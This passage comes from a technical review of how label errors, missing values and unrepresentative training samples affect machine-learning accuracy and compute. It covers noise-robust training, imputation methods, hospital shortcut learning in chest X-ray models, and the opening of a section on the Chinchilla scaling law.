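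Few of the causes are random. A typing error had created a genus that didn't exist in the collection. One project wrote "cf." and the others "aff." in the name of the same species, which split it into two classes. About three-quarters of the images labelled as one genus belonged to three other genera. The same expert provided all the labels in the collection, yet the error rate ranged from 1.2% in one project to 8.3% in another. Such errors repeat, so they add up within a batch instead of cancelling, and a network can learn them as easily as it learns a true pattern. The early peak that Arpit and colleagues observed doesn't protect against errors that are themselves simple patterns.

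Hu and colleagues trained a standard image network on the uncorrected labels, starting from a version already trained on ImageNet. In its best run, the network misclassified 4.02% of test images. They note that this is below the 5.58% noise rate and conclude that such networks can learn well from noisy labels without special techniques. The comparison favors the network because they had deleted the unusable images from the test set. The original labels were wrong for 320 (2.3%) of the 13,845 rechecked images that remained, so the expert was more accurate than the network on those images. Nobody has yet cleaned the training set, so it is unknown how much better the network would have done with correct labels.

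Hu and colleagues checked the test set before scoring, which is unusual. Most label-flipping experiments treat a public dataset's original labels as correct, so any existing errors affect both the supposedly clean baseline and the test scores.

### What noise-robust training costs

Many researchers have designed training methods that resist wrong labels. Several of the best known rely on networks learning shared patterns first, so an example with a large loss early in training is more likely to be mislabelled.

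Co-teaching, introduced in 2018, trains two networks of the same design from different random starts. Both networks compute the loss on every example in each batch. Each selects the examples with the smallest losses, leaving out a share that matches the estimated noise rate, and the other network updates its parameters on only that selection. A single network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Two networks with different starts make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

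DivideMix, from 2020, keeps the two networks but tries to get some use out of the suspect examples:

1. Both networks train briefly on all the labels.
2. Before each further epoch, each network computes its loss on the whole training set. A statistical procedure fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses and gives each example a probability of belonging to the low-loss, presumably clean group.
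3. Each network's probabilities divide the data into trusted and untrusted examples for the other network.
4. The method discards the untrusted labels and replaces them with the average prediction of both networks on altered copies of the image. It blends each trusted label with the network's own prediction, more strongly if the label looks doubtful.
5. The networks train on mixtures of two images with correspondingly mixed labels, which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

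Based on the steps involved, Co-teaching takes about 1.7 times as much compute as ordinary training when it leaves out 20% of examples. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of 3 predictions per image, 1 for the prediction itself and 2 for the backward pass. Each Co-teaching network makes a prediction for every image but runs the backward pass on only 80% of them, so it takes the equivalent of 2.6 predictions per image, and the two networks together take 5.2.

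DivideMix in its usual form makes two altered copies of every image. If it treats half the labels as unreliable, each network makes an average of 3 predictions per image to produce the new labels, and training on two mixed images takes as much computation as 6 more. The two networks together use the equivalent of 18 predictions per image, and sorting the data adds 2. The total of 20 is nearly seven times the computation of ordinary training per epoch. Running times also depend on the hardware and the number of epochs.

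Co-teaching's extra compute can be worthwhile when the label errors are random. Suppose a two-class dataset has 100,000 examples and η = 0.2. If Co-teaching removed every mislabeled example and no others, it would learn from 80,000 clean examples using 1.7 times the usual compute. Under the formula for random flips, ordinary training would need about 222,000 noisy examples to learn as much, which would take 2.2 times the usual compute and require collecting more data. Real selection is imperfect, which reduces or reverses this advantage.

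On the ostracods, the extra compute mostly brought no improvement. Hu and colleagues trained each method five times for 300 epochs, starting each time from the network pretrained on ImageNet. Their averages for one network design appear below. The F1 score combines the share of a genus's specimens that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that genus that are correct. Averaging the score over all genera gives rare and common genera equal weight.

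| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 76.5% |
| Co-teaching | 94.8% | 68.2% |
| DivideMix | 93.1% | 47.8% |
| Removing suspected errors first, then ordinary training | 94.9% | 72.3% |
| Part-level labels (uses crops of each image) | 96.7% | 74.1% |

Only the crop-based method had higher accuracy than ordinary training, by about one percentage point, and none had a higher F1 score. F1 probably collapsed under DivideMix because of how the method handles rare classes. One species accounts for over 30% of the specimens, and a network trained on few examples of a genus will have a large loss on them even if their labels are right. Rolnick and colleagues had already remarked that cleaning methods often have difficulty distinguishing mislabelled examples from hard ones.

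Hu and colleagues also gave one method the actual rates at which the expert had confused each genus with every other, which developers wouldn't normally have. The method still reached only 82.6% accuracy. It was trained on fewer genera, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others, but such a large gap suggests that the errors depended on the individual specimen, which class-level correction can't repair.

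The ostracod results may not hold for other data, because the noise rate was low, pretraining may already have supplied most of the available robustness, and the team kept nearly all of DivideMix's standard settings. DivideMix had earlier done well on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. Jiang and colleagues report that their robust method, which favours low-loss examples and mixes pairs of images, consistently beat the alternatives on their web label errors. It also improved accuracy by 3% on WebVision, a collection of 2.2 million web images with naturally occurring errors. Robust training therefore seems most promising for large web collections with many errors. For a small expert collection with rare classes, ordinary training from a pretrained network is the better first choice and needs less compute.

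Compute can also be used to find label errors for a person to correct. Hu and colleagues split their data into ten parts and, for each part, trained 14 different networks on the other nine. They flagged an image if fewer than half of the 14 networks predicted its label. These 140 training runs found 71% of the known errors. A method called confident learning, which needed the outputs of only ten networks, found 59% with less than a tenth of the compute. In the genus where most labels were wrong, the 140 runs found under 6% of the errors because the networks had learned to predict the wrong label.

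### Tables and DNA sequences

Large image networks can memorise almost anything, so the smaller models that many organisations use on tables of customers or patients may behave differently. Budach and colleagues flipped labels in three such tables, covering credit applicants, contraceptive choices and telephone customers, each with 1,000 to about 7,000 rows. They trained each of five kinds of classifier five times at every noise level.

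For most classifiers, flipping up to 20% of the training labels lowered the F1 score by no more than 10%. On the credit and contraceptive data, the score fell almost linearly. On the telephone data, the largest table, the scores of the two linear models stayed fairly steady until about half the labels were wrong, then dropped steeply. One would expect this from the theory of random flips in two classes, because the correct label remains the most common one until the flip rate η reaches one half. A linear model has too few parameters to memorise individual rows, so with enough data the errors average out.

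Budach and colleagues also added random errors to numerical labels, such as used-car prices, with each error equally likely to raise or lower the value. With 15,157 cars and eight columns, linear models lost little accuracy, while models based on decision trees, which can fit individual rows more closely, lost a great deal. On house prices, with 1,460 rows and 79 columns, the linear models deteriorated too. The harm from a given noise rate therefore depends on how much data there is for each parameter the model estimates.

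In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) randomly mislabelled short DNA fragments, then used them to train a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (a combination of many trees) to identify which of three viruses a fragment came from. Software had generated the 5,869 training fragments and 6,000 test fragments from known genomes, so the test labels were certain to be correct, an advantage few other experiments have.

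They call the results "ambiguous". The decision tree's mix of predictions hardly changed however many labels were wrong. The random forest's predictions shifted when about 75% of labels were wrong. This is close to two-thirds, the point at which the correct label would stop being the most common one if there are three classes and errors are spread evenly. The neural network stopped predicting one of the viruses at a much lower noise rate, and its predictions fluctuated between the other two. However, these results only measure how often each model predicted each virus. A model that guessed at random would also predict each about a third of the time, so the tree's stability doesn't show that it stayed accurate.

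In a further experiment, Karr and Ruane combined mislabelling with damage to the sequences. The three models tended to agree with one another less when mislabelling made up more of the corruption. Karr and Ruane take this as a sign that wrong labels are more disruptive than damaged sequences. However, the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because models can agree on a wrong answer.

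The neural network's swings may be partly due to chance. The network was very small and used default settings, and Karr and Ruane ran the mislabelling experiment only once. Budach and colleagues, who repeated every run, found that the results of their neural network and one of their linear models varied the most between runs when labels were wrong. A developer who trains such a model once on noisy labels could get an unusually good or bad result, and would need several more runs to find out which.

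## Experiments with missing values and faulty inputs

Wrong labels can harm a model only during training, because a trained model makes predictions from inputs alone. Missing or garbled inputs can also cause wrong predictions after training, even if every training example was perfect.

### Blanks in training, in use, or in both

Budach and colleagues wrote a small program, called a polluter, for each of six faults: missing values, faulty inputs, wrong labels, duplicate rows, inconsistent spellings and uneven class sizes. They split each table into 80% training data and 20% test data. Each polluter then damaged the training data, the test data or both, in steps from no damage to complete damage. The final version of the study, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), covers 19 algorithms.

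The missing-value polluter deletes values completely at random (MCAR) and replaces them with a placeholder outside the column's normal range, such as −1 for an age. This did the most damage when only the test data had missing values, with classifiers doing worse than always predicting the most common class. To see why, suppose a linear model has learned that a used car loses £500 of value per year of age. It would treat an age of −1 as one year younger than new and add £500 to the price, or £500,000 if the placeholder were −1,000.

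Blanks that occurred only in the training data did surprisingly little harm to classifiers, as long as fewer than about 40% of values were missing. The remaining values were a random sample, so a model could still learn how each column relates to the answer, and the complete test data contained no placeholders. On the telephone customer data, one linear classifier's performance collapsed once more than half the values were missing. The performance of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, dropped sharply above 80%.

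When both the training data and the test data have blanks, the model can learn during training what to predict when the input contains the placeholder, as expected from the theory of constant filling. On house prices, models did better with blanks in both parts than with blanks in only one. But learning to recognise a blank doesn't recover the missing value. On film ratings and COVID patient records, scores fell faster with blanks in both parts than with blanks in the training data alone. Budach and colleagues suggest training on data with a moderate share of blanks if the data will have blanks in use and nobody knows how to fill them.

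In all three scenarios, performance dropped more for models that predict numbers than for classifiers. Random forests and gradient boosting usually declined most slowly, and linear models declined fastest when only the test data had missing values.

Wrong inputs had less uniform effects. The polluter added random errors to numbers and replaced categories with other categories. As the test inputs became less accurate, the linear classifiers' F1 fell almost linearly, and it was down about 10 percentage points when input accuracy reached 0.5. The effects of errors in the training inputs were harder to predict. On the contraceptive data, classifiers lost little performance until input accuracy fell to 0.8 and then deteriorated quickly, while on the credit data a small neural network lost over 10 points after only a little noise. In the regression tasks, wrong inputs did the most damage on the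 used-car table. It has only eight columns, so the others probably contain little information to make up for a wrong one.

Duplicate rows and inconsistent spellings mostly had small effects, which Budach and colleagues define as less than 5 points when data quality falls to about half. In one exception, a neural network's score on the 1,000-row credit table dropped with only 5% duplicates. Duplicates that don't lower the score can still waste compute. Doubling a table with exact copies doubles the time per epoch and adds no information.

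These experiments can't separate the harm of losing a value from the harm of the placeholder that replaced it, which the researchers picked by hand for each column. In some cases the placeholder clearly caused the harm. One clustering method failed almost completely on a forestry table with 10% of its values missing, apparently because the rows with placeholders formed their own clusters. The experiments also covered only values missing completely at random (MCAR), the mildest mechanism, and ran every model with near-default settings.

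### How imputation methods work and what they cost

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is missing. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the patients, often five, whose recorded values are most similar and uses their average blood pressure. It needs no training, but it must compare each incomplete row with all the stored rows. If a table doubles in size, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples.

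Multiple Imputation by Chained Equations (MICE) works in rounds:

1. Fill every blank with a rough guess, such as the column's average.
2. Take one column, fit a regression that predicts it from all the others, and replace its guesses with the predictions.
3. Do the same for every other incomplete column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, because better guesses in one column improve the regressions for the rest.

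In its full form, MICE draws each value from a range of plausible ones instead of using the single best prediction. With 20 incomplete columns and 100 rounds, it fits up to 2,000 regressions, but each takes little compute. MissForest follows the same loop but fits a random forest at step 2, which can capture curved relationships and interactions between columns. With ten trees per forest, the same 100 rounds would require 20,000 trees.

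Neural networks can also fill in missing values. An autoencoder, for example, can learn to do this by learning to reproduce the rows it receives. Like other neural networks, it trains for many epochs.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux compared some of these methods with a much simpler one, which estimates once how each pair of columns varies together and then uses a formula to fill every blank with its expected value, as if the data followed a multidimensional bell curve. The simpler method was about a hundred times faster than missForest. MissForest recovered the deleted values best when 20% were missing, but the simpler method did best when 50% were missing.

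### How much the choice of method matters

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues compared four imputation methods in *Missing Data Under Green AI Umbrella* (2025). They took ten complete datasets, most of them medical, with between 61 and 1,385 rows, and deleted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the values under each of the three mechanisms (MCAR, MAR and MNAR). After imputation, they trained XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, to sort the rows into two classes. On the complete data, its average F1 score was 0.708. The table gives some of the results after imputation. The last column is the average distance between filled-in and true values, with each input column scaled from 0 to 1.

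| Method | F1, 5% missing (MCAR) | F1, 40% missing (MCAR) | F1, 40% missing (MNAR) | Imputation error, 40% missing (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.306 |
| missForest | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.294 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.656 | 0.630 | 0.609 | 0.293 |
| Autoencoder | 0.513 | 0.341 | 0.424 | 0.179 |

With MICE, raising the share of missing values from 5% to 40% under MCAR lowered F1 by 0.022. Using the autoencoder instead of MICE at 40% lowered it by 0.306, so a poor choice of method can do far more harm than the missing values themselves. However, this conclusion depends entirely on the autoencoder. The F1 scores of the other three methods were never more than 0.036 apart at any missing rate or under any mechanism, and nearly all of them lost more than that relative to the complete data.

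The reason for the autoencoder's poor results is unclear. F1 fell by almost 0.2 when only 5% of values were missing, which is hard to explain by inaccurate imputation alone. Mangussi and colleagues suspect that the network was too complex for such data, which is plausible given that the smallest dataset had 61 rows. At 40% missing under MNAR, the autoencoder's imputed values were the closest to the truth, but the classifier trained on them performed worst, so a developer who chose the method with the lowest imputation error would have ended up with the worst classifier.

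Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured how much predictions improve when imputation does. They deleted 20% or 50% of values completely at random from 19 datasets, filled them in with four methods of very different quality, and trained three kinds of model on the results. They scored both the imputed values and the predictions by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the estimates account for. An improvement of 0.1 in the R² of the imputed values typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the gain was at most a quarter of that. Switching from the worst imputation method to the best raised the R² of the imputed values by about 0.3, but raised the R² of XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

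The gain from better imputation was smaller still when the model also received a mask, which is a set of extra columns marking which values were blank. The gain also shrank under a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) mechanism that removed high values more often. In that setting, without a mask, better imputation made XGBoost slightly worse on average. Filling blanks with the column's average left them recognisable, while more realistic estimates hid them.

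Le Morvan and Varoquaux used values missing completely at random (MCAR) in their main experiments because imputation should work best in that setting, so the small gains they found from better imputation are probably close to an upper limit for flexible models. The case for careful imputation is stronger for simple models. Of the three types of model they tested, a basic neural network gained the most from it.

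XGBoost can also handle missing values without imputation. When it splits the rows on a column with blanks, it tries putting the incomplete rows on each side and keeps whichever arrangement gives the smaller error. With half of all values missing and no mask, this worked better for XGBoost than any of the imputation methods, and it adds very little compute. Mangussi and colleagues used XGBoost but tested neither this option nor filling with the average, the methods that need the least compute.

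Large health databases, where values are missing naturally, gave similar results. Le Morvan and Varoquaux summarise a 2022 benchmark by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who tested gradient-boosted trees with missing values either filled in by the average, the median, nearest neighbours or MICE, or handled by the trees themselves. Adding a mask improved predictions significantly, and no method was significantly better than filling with the average plus a mask. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommended letting the trees handle missing values because this takes relatively little computation.

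Le Morvan and Varoquaux's MCAR experiments took about a million runs and 325 days of processor time, a fifth of it for imputation. A team with a single dataset would need far fewer runs, but the number still multiplies if the team tries every imputation method with every model and every setting. For a flexible model, starting with built-in handling of missing values or with the average plus a mask avoids most of those runs and probably loses little accuracy.

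### A carbon cap on imputation

Mangussi and colleagues wanted to include emissions in the choice of method. Their procedure picks the method with the lowest value of

0.5 × (1 − F1) + 0.5 × imputation error

among those that emit no more than 0.01166 kg of CO₂ and keep F1 within 15% of its value on complete data. The cap corresponds to ten minutes of running time. At the assumed 0.2 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour it allows about 58 watt-hours, roughly what a laptop battery holds. The estimate behind it assumed a more powerful graphics card than the one in the machine that ran the experiments.

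The team tracked the emissions of each imputation run with CodeCarbon but did not report figures for each method, so readers cannot tell how much carbon the cap saved, if any. Averaged over all missing rates, the procedure chose MICE for MCAR, nearest neighbours for MAR and missForest for MNAR. By the reported scores, each would have been chosen without the cap. At 20% missing under MCAR, however, the procedure chose missForest with a value of 0.2505, although the published averages give MICE 0.2435. Either the cap excluded MICE in that case or the tables contain an error.

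For tables this small, the cap is more useful as an example for larger jobs than for what it saves. On a larger dataset of 19,000 COVID patients, with up to 10% of values deleted, the procedure selected MICE under all three missingness mechanisms.

### Does cleaning real data help?

Deleting values from a complete table shows the effect of missing values, but real datasets contain a mixture of errors and have no clean original for comparison. For CleanML, a benchmark from 2021, Li and colleagues instead cleaned the existing errors in real datasets and compared the resulting classifiers. According to Budach and colleagues, repairing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to improve predictions, while removing duplicates and inconsistencies was more likely to have little effect. The experiments with polluters produced the same ranking. Budach and colleagues also cite a finding by Neutatz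 and colleagues that most benchmark datasets contain few real errors, and that these have an insignificant effect on performance even when left uncleaned. An experiment on such a dataset could easily make cleaning seem useless because there was little to clean.

Companies often change how they clean incoming data without retraining the model, because retraining costs money. Nevin, Lees and Groth (2025) tested the effects of doing this in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*. They used two datasets from CleanML, predicting a person's age from US census records and the price of a listing from 33,145 Airbnb listings. About a fifth of the listings had missing values and about a tenth were duplicates.

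The experiment on the listings combined seven ways of treating missing values, seven of treating extreme values and two of treating duplicates, for a total of 98 cleaning procedures. It applied all 98 to both the training and test data, trained three types of model on every version of the training data, and tested each model on every version of the test data. This was repeated for 20 random splits of the data. A smaller version of the experiment used three cleaning procedures on the census records. Together, the two experiments trained over 6,000 models and took about 591 hours of computing.

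Training a random forest on data cleaned in the same way as the test data gave the highest score for only 5 of the 98 test versions.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because if all 98 training procedures were equally good, the matching one would come first only about once in 98 times. Nevin and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 87 of the 98 cases, but they compared the matching procedure with the one that scored highest on the same data, which favours the highest scorer. Only six procedures shared all the first places, which is better evidence, so some probably do produce more adaptable models. The differences were not significant for one of the other two types of model. The experiment shows that matching isn't always best, but it gives no rule for choosing a better mismatch, and trying all 98 procedures means training 98 models instead of one.

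Changing how the test data were cleaned often affected the score more than changing the training data did. Nevin and colleagues suggest that updating the cleaning in production might therefore be more effective than retraining, provided that the cleaned data reflect reality more accurately. That condition is hard to meet, because deleting incomplete listings removes cases from the test, and some of the procedures also replaced extreme prices, which the model was supposed to predict. A score can rise because the test has become easier, even if the model predicts the prices of real listings no better than before.

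In the census data, treating missing values differently in training and test data clearly hurt performance. One treatment was to write "MISSING" in blank categories. When the test data contained this word, models trained on data that also contained it did far better than those trained on data in which the blanks had been deleted or filled with the most common category. The word works like a mask, and it helps only if the model could learn its meaning during training.

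Nevin and colleagues found that racial minorities were more likely to have missing values in the census data. Deleting every incomplete row, 7.4% of the table, therefore also changes the mix of people the model learns from, which an average score may not show.

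## Experiments with unrepresentative training samples

Deleting incomplete rows leaves fewer examples and changes the mix of people in a table, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. Experiments on representation separate the two effects by keeping the training method and number of examples fixed and varying only which people the examples come from.

### How accuracy depends on a group's share

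Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, split each of five datasets into two groups, for example skin photographs of patients above and below 55, or reviews of history and fantasy books. They trained models on samples of constant size in which one group's share ran from nothing to everything. After further runs with different totals, they fitted this formula to each group's loss:

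loss for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own examples, the second covers what it can learn from any group's examples, and δ is the loss that remains no matter how much data there is.

The relative size of the terms varied a lot between tasks. In a task with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the second term was nearly zero, so pictures of cars and planes did not improve accuracy on horses and birds. For the book reviews, the total number of training examples also mattered.

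Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients and a developer can afford 1,000 labelled examples. Proportional sampling gives the group 100. To minimise the average loss over all patients, the developer should shift examples towards the group until one more example would lower the average equally in either group. If γ is a group's share of the population, an extra example lowers the average by an amount proportional to γ × σ² × n_g^(−p−1). Setting these amounts equal gives

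best share of group g, proportional to (γ × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

With equal σ and p = 1, the weights are √0.1 = 0.32 and √0.9 = 0.95, so the small group should supply 25% of the examples. With p = 0.5, close to the fitted values for the animal and vehicle photographs, it should supply 19%. Both figures exceed the group's 10% share of the population, so over-representing a minority can also reduce the average error across all patients.

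The saving in data is modest, though. Based on the first term of the formula alone, a proportional sample would need 25% more data to reach the same average loss at p = 1, and 6% more at p = 0.5. In the experiments, too, the average loss hardly changed over the middle range of shares. It rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs. The losses of the separate groups changed much more than the average did.

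Fine-tuning a pretrained model on more examples from a group does not always make it more accurate on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on 11 mixes of each pair of groups, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data had none from there. A group's scarcity in the pretraining data did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from more examples. The distance between the two groups in the pretrained model's internal representation was a better predictor. If the model represents young and old lungs similarly, a rule it learns from one also works on the other. The researchers also tried power-law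 formulas like the one above, but the fits were so unstable that they used straight lines instead.

### How a second hospital can make a model worse

Developers often add a whole dataset to their existing data rather than swap one group's examples for another's. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays with nine diagnostic labels to test the effect of adding data this way. They trained one model on images from one hospital and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested each on new images from both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. When they kept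 the total number of images constant, the score fell in 51% of comparisons.

They attribute the harm to a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease:

1. Hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another.
2. In the pooled data, the hospital therefore carries information about the label. An image from the first collection is about five times as likely to show pneumonia.
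3. The images reveal their origin. From a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels, a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.
4. Training rewards any change that lowers the average loss, so the model learns to raise its estimate for images from the first hospital and lower it for the second.
5. Healthy patients at the first hospital and sick patients at the second don't fit this pattern, and the model makes more mistakes on them.

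In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the rest, as this account predicts. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but seldom with pneumonia. However, the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so these models were already missing most sick patients in some group. Adding a hospital with few cases may have made them less likely to diagnose pneumonia, which would lower worst-group accuracy even if they used no shortcut.

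In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai in New York and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia made up 5% of every dataset, and the datasets differed only in how the cases were split between the two sites. The researchers scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the score doesn't depend on the cutoff for calling a patient sick.

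| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sites | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the higher the model scored at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but its score in Indiana was lower than with equal rates. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, though the gap between the columns is much clearer.

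A shortcut doesn't explain every failure of this kind. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added abnormal cases from two outside collections to a training set of breast-screening images from Newfoundland. AUC on the Newfoundland test fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. All the healthy examples came from Newfoundland, so an outside origin always meant "abnormal", and the network's features identified the source almost perfectly. They conclude that the model learned to detect the source, but such a model should have done very well on test sets that included outside cases, and this one scored only about 0.65 on them. Another possible cause is that every training batch contained exactly 20 abnormal images. Newfoundland had only 149 suspicious exams,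 so outside cases would have taken most of those 20 places.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained over 28,000 models on patient records without images to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. Adding one hospital's records to the training data raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Death rates among male patients ranged from 1.6% to 9.8% across the 12 hospitals, so a pattern that holds at one may not hold at another.

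### One model at several sites

When Zech and colleagues pooled the two sites' data without adjusting the pneumonia rates (34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH), their model scored 0.931 on a pooled test but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

In Indiana the pooled model scored 0.815, well below its original test score of 0.931 but above the 0.756 and 0.725 of the models trained on a single site. Pooling had probably improved the model, but it had inflated the test score far more. Using one hospital's data wouldn't necessarily have avoided the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency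 department, so a model could use where an X-ray was taken to help predict pneumonia.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets for measuring such drops in many fields. A tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% at the hospitals in its training data to 70.3% at a new one. The F1 score of software that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras fell from 47.0 at familiar camera locations to 31.0 at new ones. These drops aren't typical, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a real change of setting did little harm. Scores can also fall because a new site is intrinsically harder. To check this for wheat detection, they included some images from the new region in the training data. This raised the score there from 49.6 to 63.3, so most of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

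The tumour result still holds for a network trained from scratch. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a run in which such a network was 96.8% accurate on data from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on data from two others.

Larger pretrained models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, does poorly on the WILDS animal and satellite images without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brings large gains, but the gains from one established method were more limited in unfamiliar settings. *WildIng* (2026) reports that wildlife models built on CLIP often misidentify animals in new regions, based on models trained on African photographs and tested on American ones.

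### What the remedies bought

The easiest remedy is to change how much each example counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on examples from under-represented groups, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Rolf and colleagues found that both methods helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, but that a well-chosen training set helped more. Weighting had little effect on random forests and made the book-rating model worse. In WILDS, group DRO raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of online comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but did worse than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. Most of those nine test models on new places or sources, such as a new hospital, and reweighting images from the old hospitals cannot add information about the new one.

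Balancing the disease rates across hospitals removes the link between an image's source and its label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. This improved 45 of the 47 cases in which adding a second hospital's data had done harm, but only 33 of them ended up better than a model trained on one hospital. Balancing also worsened 26 of the 61 cases in which the added data had not done harm, probably because it discarded data. Collecting more healthy images instead also has limits. In a tumour experiment in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a moderate surplus of healthy images weakened the model's reliance on the hospital, but a very large surplus lowered accuracy again.

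Researchers can try to correct the sample itself by targeting what they collect. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, fitted their formula to it and used the result to choose how much of each genre to include in the next sample. The model performed better on the worse-served genre than it did with equal or proportional sampling, and the average loss did not rise. But the recommendations were erratic, and across ten repetitions the recommended share of one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

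In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the pilot training runs with a calculation based on how easily the model's features separate the groups. They also show that exact balance may not be worth the effort. In their idealised model, perfectly balanced data gave an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes they tried reached at least 0.918.

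Another option is to add only data that resemble the cases the model will be used on, as developers of language models also do with pretraining text. Shen and colleagues measured similarity by training a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. For one hospital, a model trained on its own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it unchanged. The similarity measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the loss of accuracy between hospitals was about 0.3 in magnitude, but differences in age, sex and race predicted that loss even less well. For another hospital, even records from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved one type of neural network.

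### Wasted or misdirected compute

An unrepresentative sample does not necessarily increase the compute used in training. The five pneumonia datasets were the same size, and Compton and colleagues stopped every run after at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of images. In both experiments, part of the compute went into learning to recognise hospitals, and more training on the same images would not have changed that. Similarly, Meng's identity implies that a larger sample selected in the same way does not bring an estimate closer to the truth.

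Irrelevant data can also waste compute. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer model on 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a study that contained only benign lesions. Removing that study raised AUC on the other images from 0.890 to 0.905. If both models trained for the same number of epochs, the worse one took 77% more compute. The three least similar intensive-care units are a comparable case, because adding three hospitals of equal size quadruples the compute per epoch.

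Researchers seldom report how much compute remedies use, but *SpurCon* (2026) compares the training speed of its method for suppressing shortcuts in medical images with that of rival methods. It trained about 5.5 times faster than two rivals, one of which trains the model twice, and about 9 times faster than a third. The choice of remedy can therefore substantially affect how much compute a developer uses, but these comparisons don't show how much a representative sample would have saved.

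The estimates of waste above are inferred from dataset sizes, because the experiments measured accuracy, not compute. Measuring waste directly would mean training models on representative samples of increasing size until one matched a model trained on the flawed data, then comparing the compute used to train those two. Rolf and colleagues came closest with their runs at different sizes and shares, but they used the runs to fit losses, and the fitted constants are too uncertain to give a reliable figure for compute.

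## How much training compute better data saves

Experiments on language models come closer to measuring wasted compute directly. Some researchers train the same model on clean and damaged text at several dataset sizes and fit a scaling law to the results. They then use it to estimate how much clean text would give the same loss as a given amount of damaged text. Others train a model on different selections of real web text and compare how much compute it needs with each one to reach the same test score.

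### The Chinchilla scaling law

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula for the loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

for N parameters and D training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both, because nothing can predict the next word perfectly. One set of estimates is A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

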